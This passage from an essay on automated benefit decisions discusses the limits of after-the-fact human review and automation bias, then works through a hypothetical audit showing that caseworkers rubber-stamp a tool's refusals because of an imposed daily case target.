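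But he also warns that a right to human review after the decision requires people to act after they have been harmed, and many lack the knowledge or means. Few patients in the nH Predict lawsuit are said to have appealed, and poor notices left people in Michigan unable to appeal in time. An agency could also use openness about automation as a reason to dismiss its reviewers, and dismissals are hard to reverse. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a very good automated checker stops giving its staff routine practice. When the checker first fails, the staff catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% at an organisation with a weaker checker.

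Declaring a refusal automated also doesn't make it lawful if the law requires someone to exercise discretion. Parliament could replace part of that discretion with a published rule, such as one that converts four-weekly pay to a monthly figure, and leave unusual cases to officials. Dent suggests that governments consider "red lines" for decisions that affect people's lives too much to be automated at all.

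### An audit of an invented agency

An agency can find out whether its officials add anything by keeping the right records. Suppose a tool handles 200,000 benefit claims a year and recommends refusing 40,000 of them. Caseworkers sign every decision, and the agency calls the tool decision support. An outside auditor asks for the following records, several of which resemble the indicators that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes for software review, such as the share of planted faults that reviewers catch unaided.

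| Record | Finding |
|---|---|
| Tool's output and signed decision for every claim | Caseworkers overrode 800 of the 40,000 recommended refusals (2%) |
| Random sample of 400 recommended refusals, decided afresh without the output | 60 recommendations were wrong, and caseworkers had overridden 6 of those |
| Time spent and documents opened | The median review took 90 seconds; in 45 of the 54 missed cases, nobody opened the payslips |
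| Planted errors | Caseworkers caught 8 of 50 at their normal pace and 36 of 50 when given 20 minutes per file |
| Log of workflow changes | Two years ago a manager raised the daily target from 30 cases to 150 without seeking approval |
| Appeals | 1,200 people appealed and 450 won |

Judging by the sample, about 6,000 (±1,400) of the recommended refusals are wrong each year, and caseworkers miss about nine in ten of them. That leaves about 5,400 people wrongly refused, of whom only 450 win on appeal. The main problem is probably time, since the same caseworkers catch far more of the planted errors when they have 20 minutes. The agency can see in the log who cut the time, so it has no excuse for blaming the caseworkers.

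The auditor concludes that the refusals are automated in practice. Spending 20 minutes on each recommended refusal would take about 12,300 more hours a year, or roughly eight full-time staff. The agency needed about 29 caseworkers when each handled 30 cases a day, and it needs about 6 now that each handles 150. Adding eight would bring the total to 14 and preserve about two thirds of the reduction in staff. Even then, caseworkers would miss more than a quarter of the wrong refusals if the planted errors are typical. The agency should therefore also look for a common cause in the 60 wrong recommendations and correct the rule. If it won't pay for the eight staff, it should tell claimants that software refuses their claims, provided the law allows software to do so.
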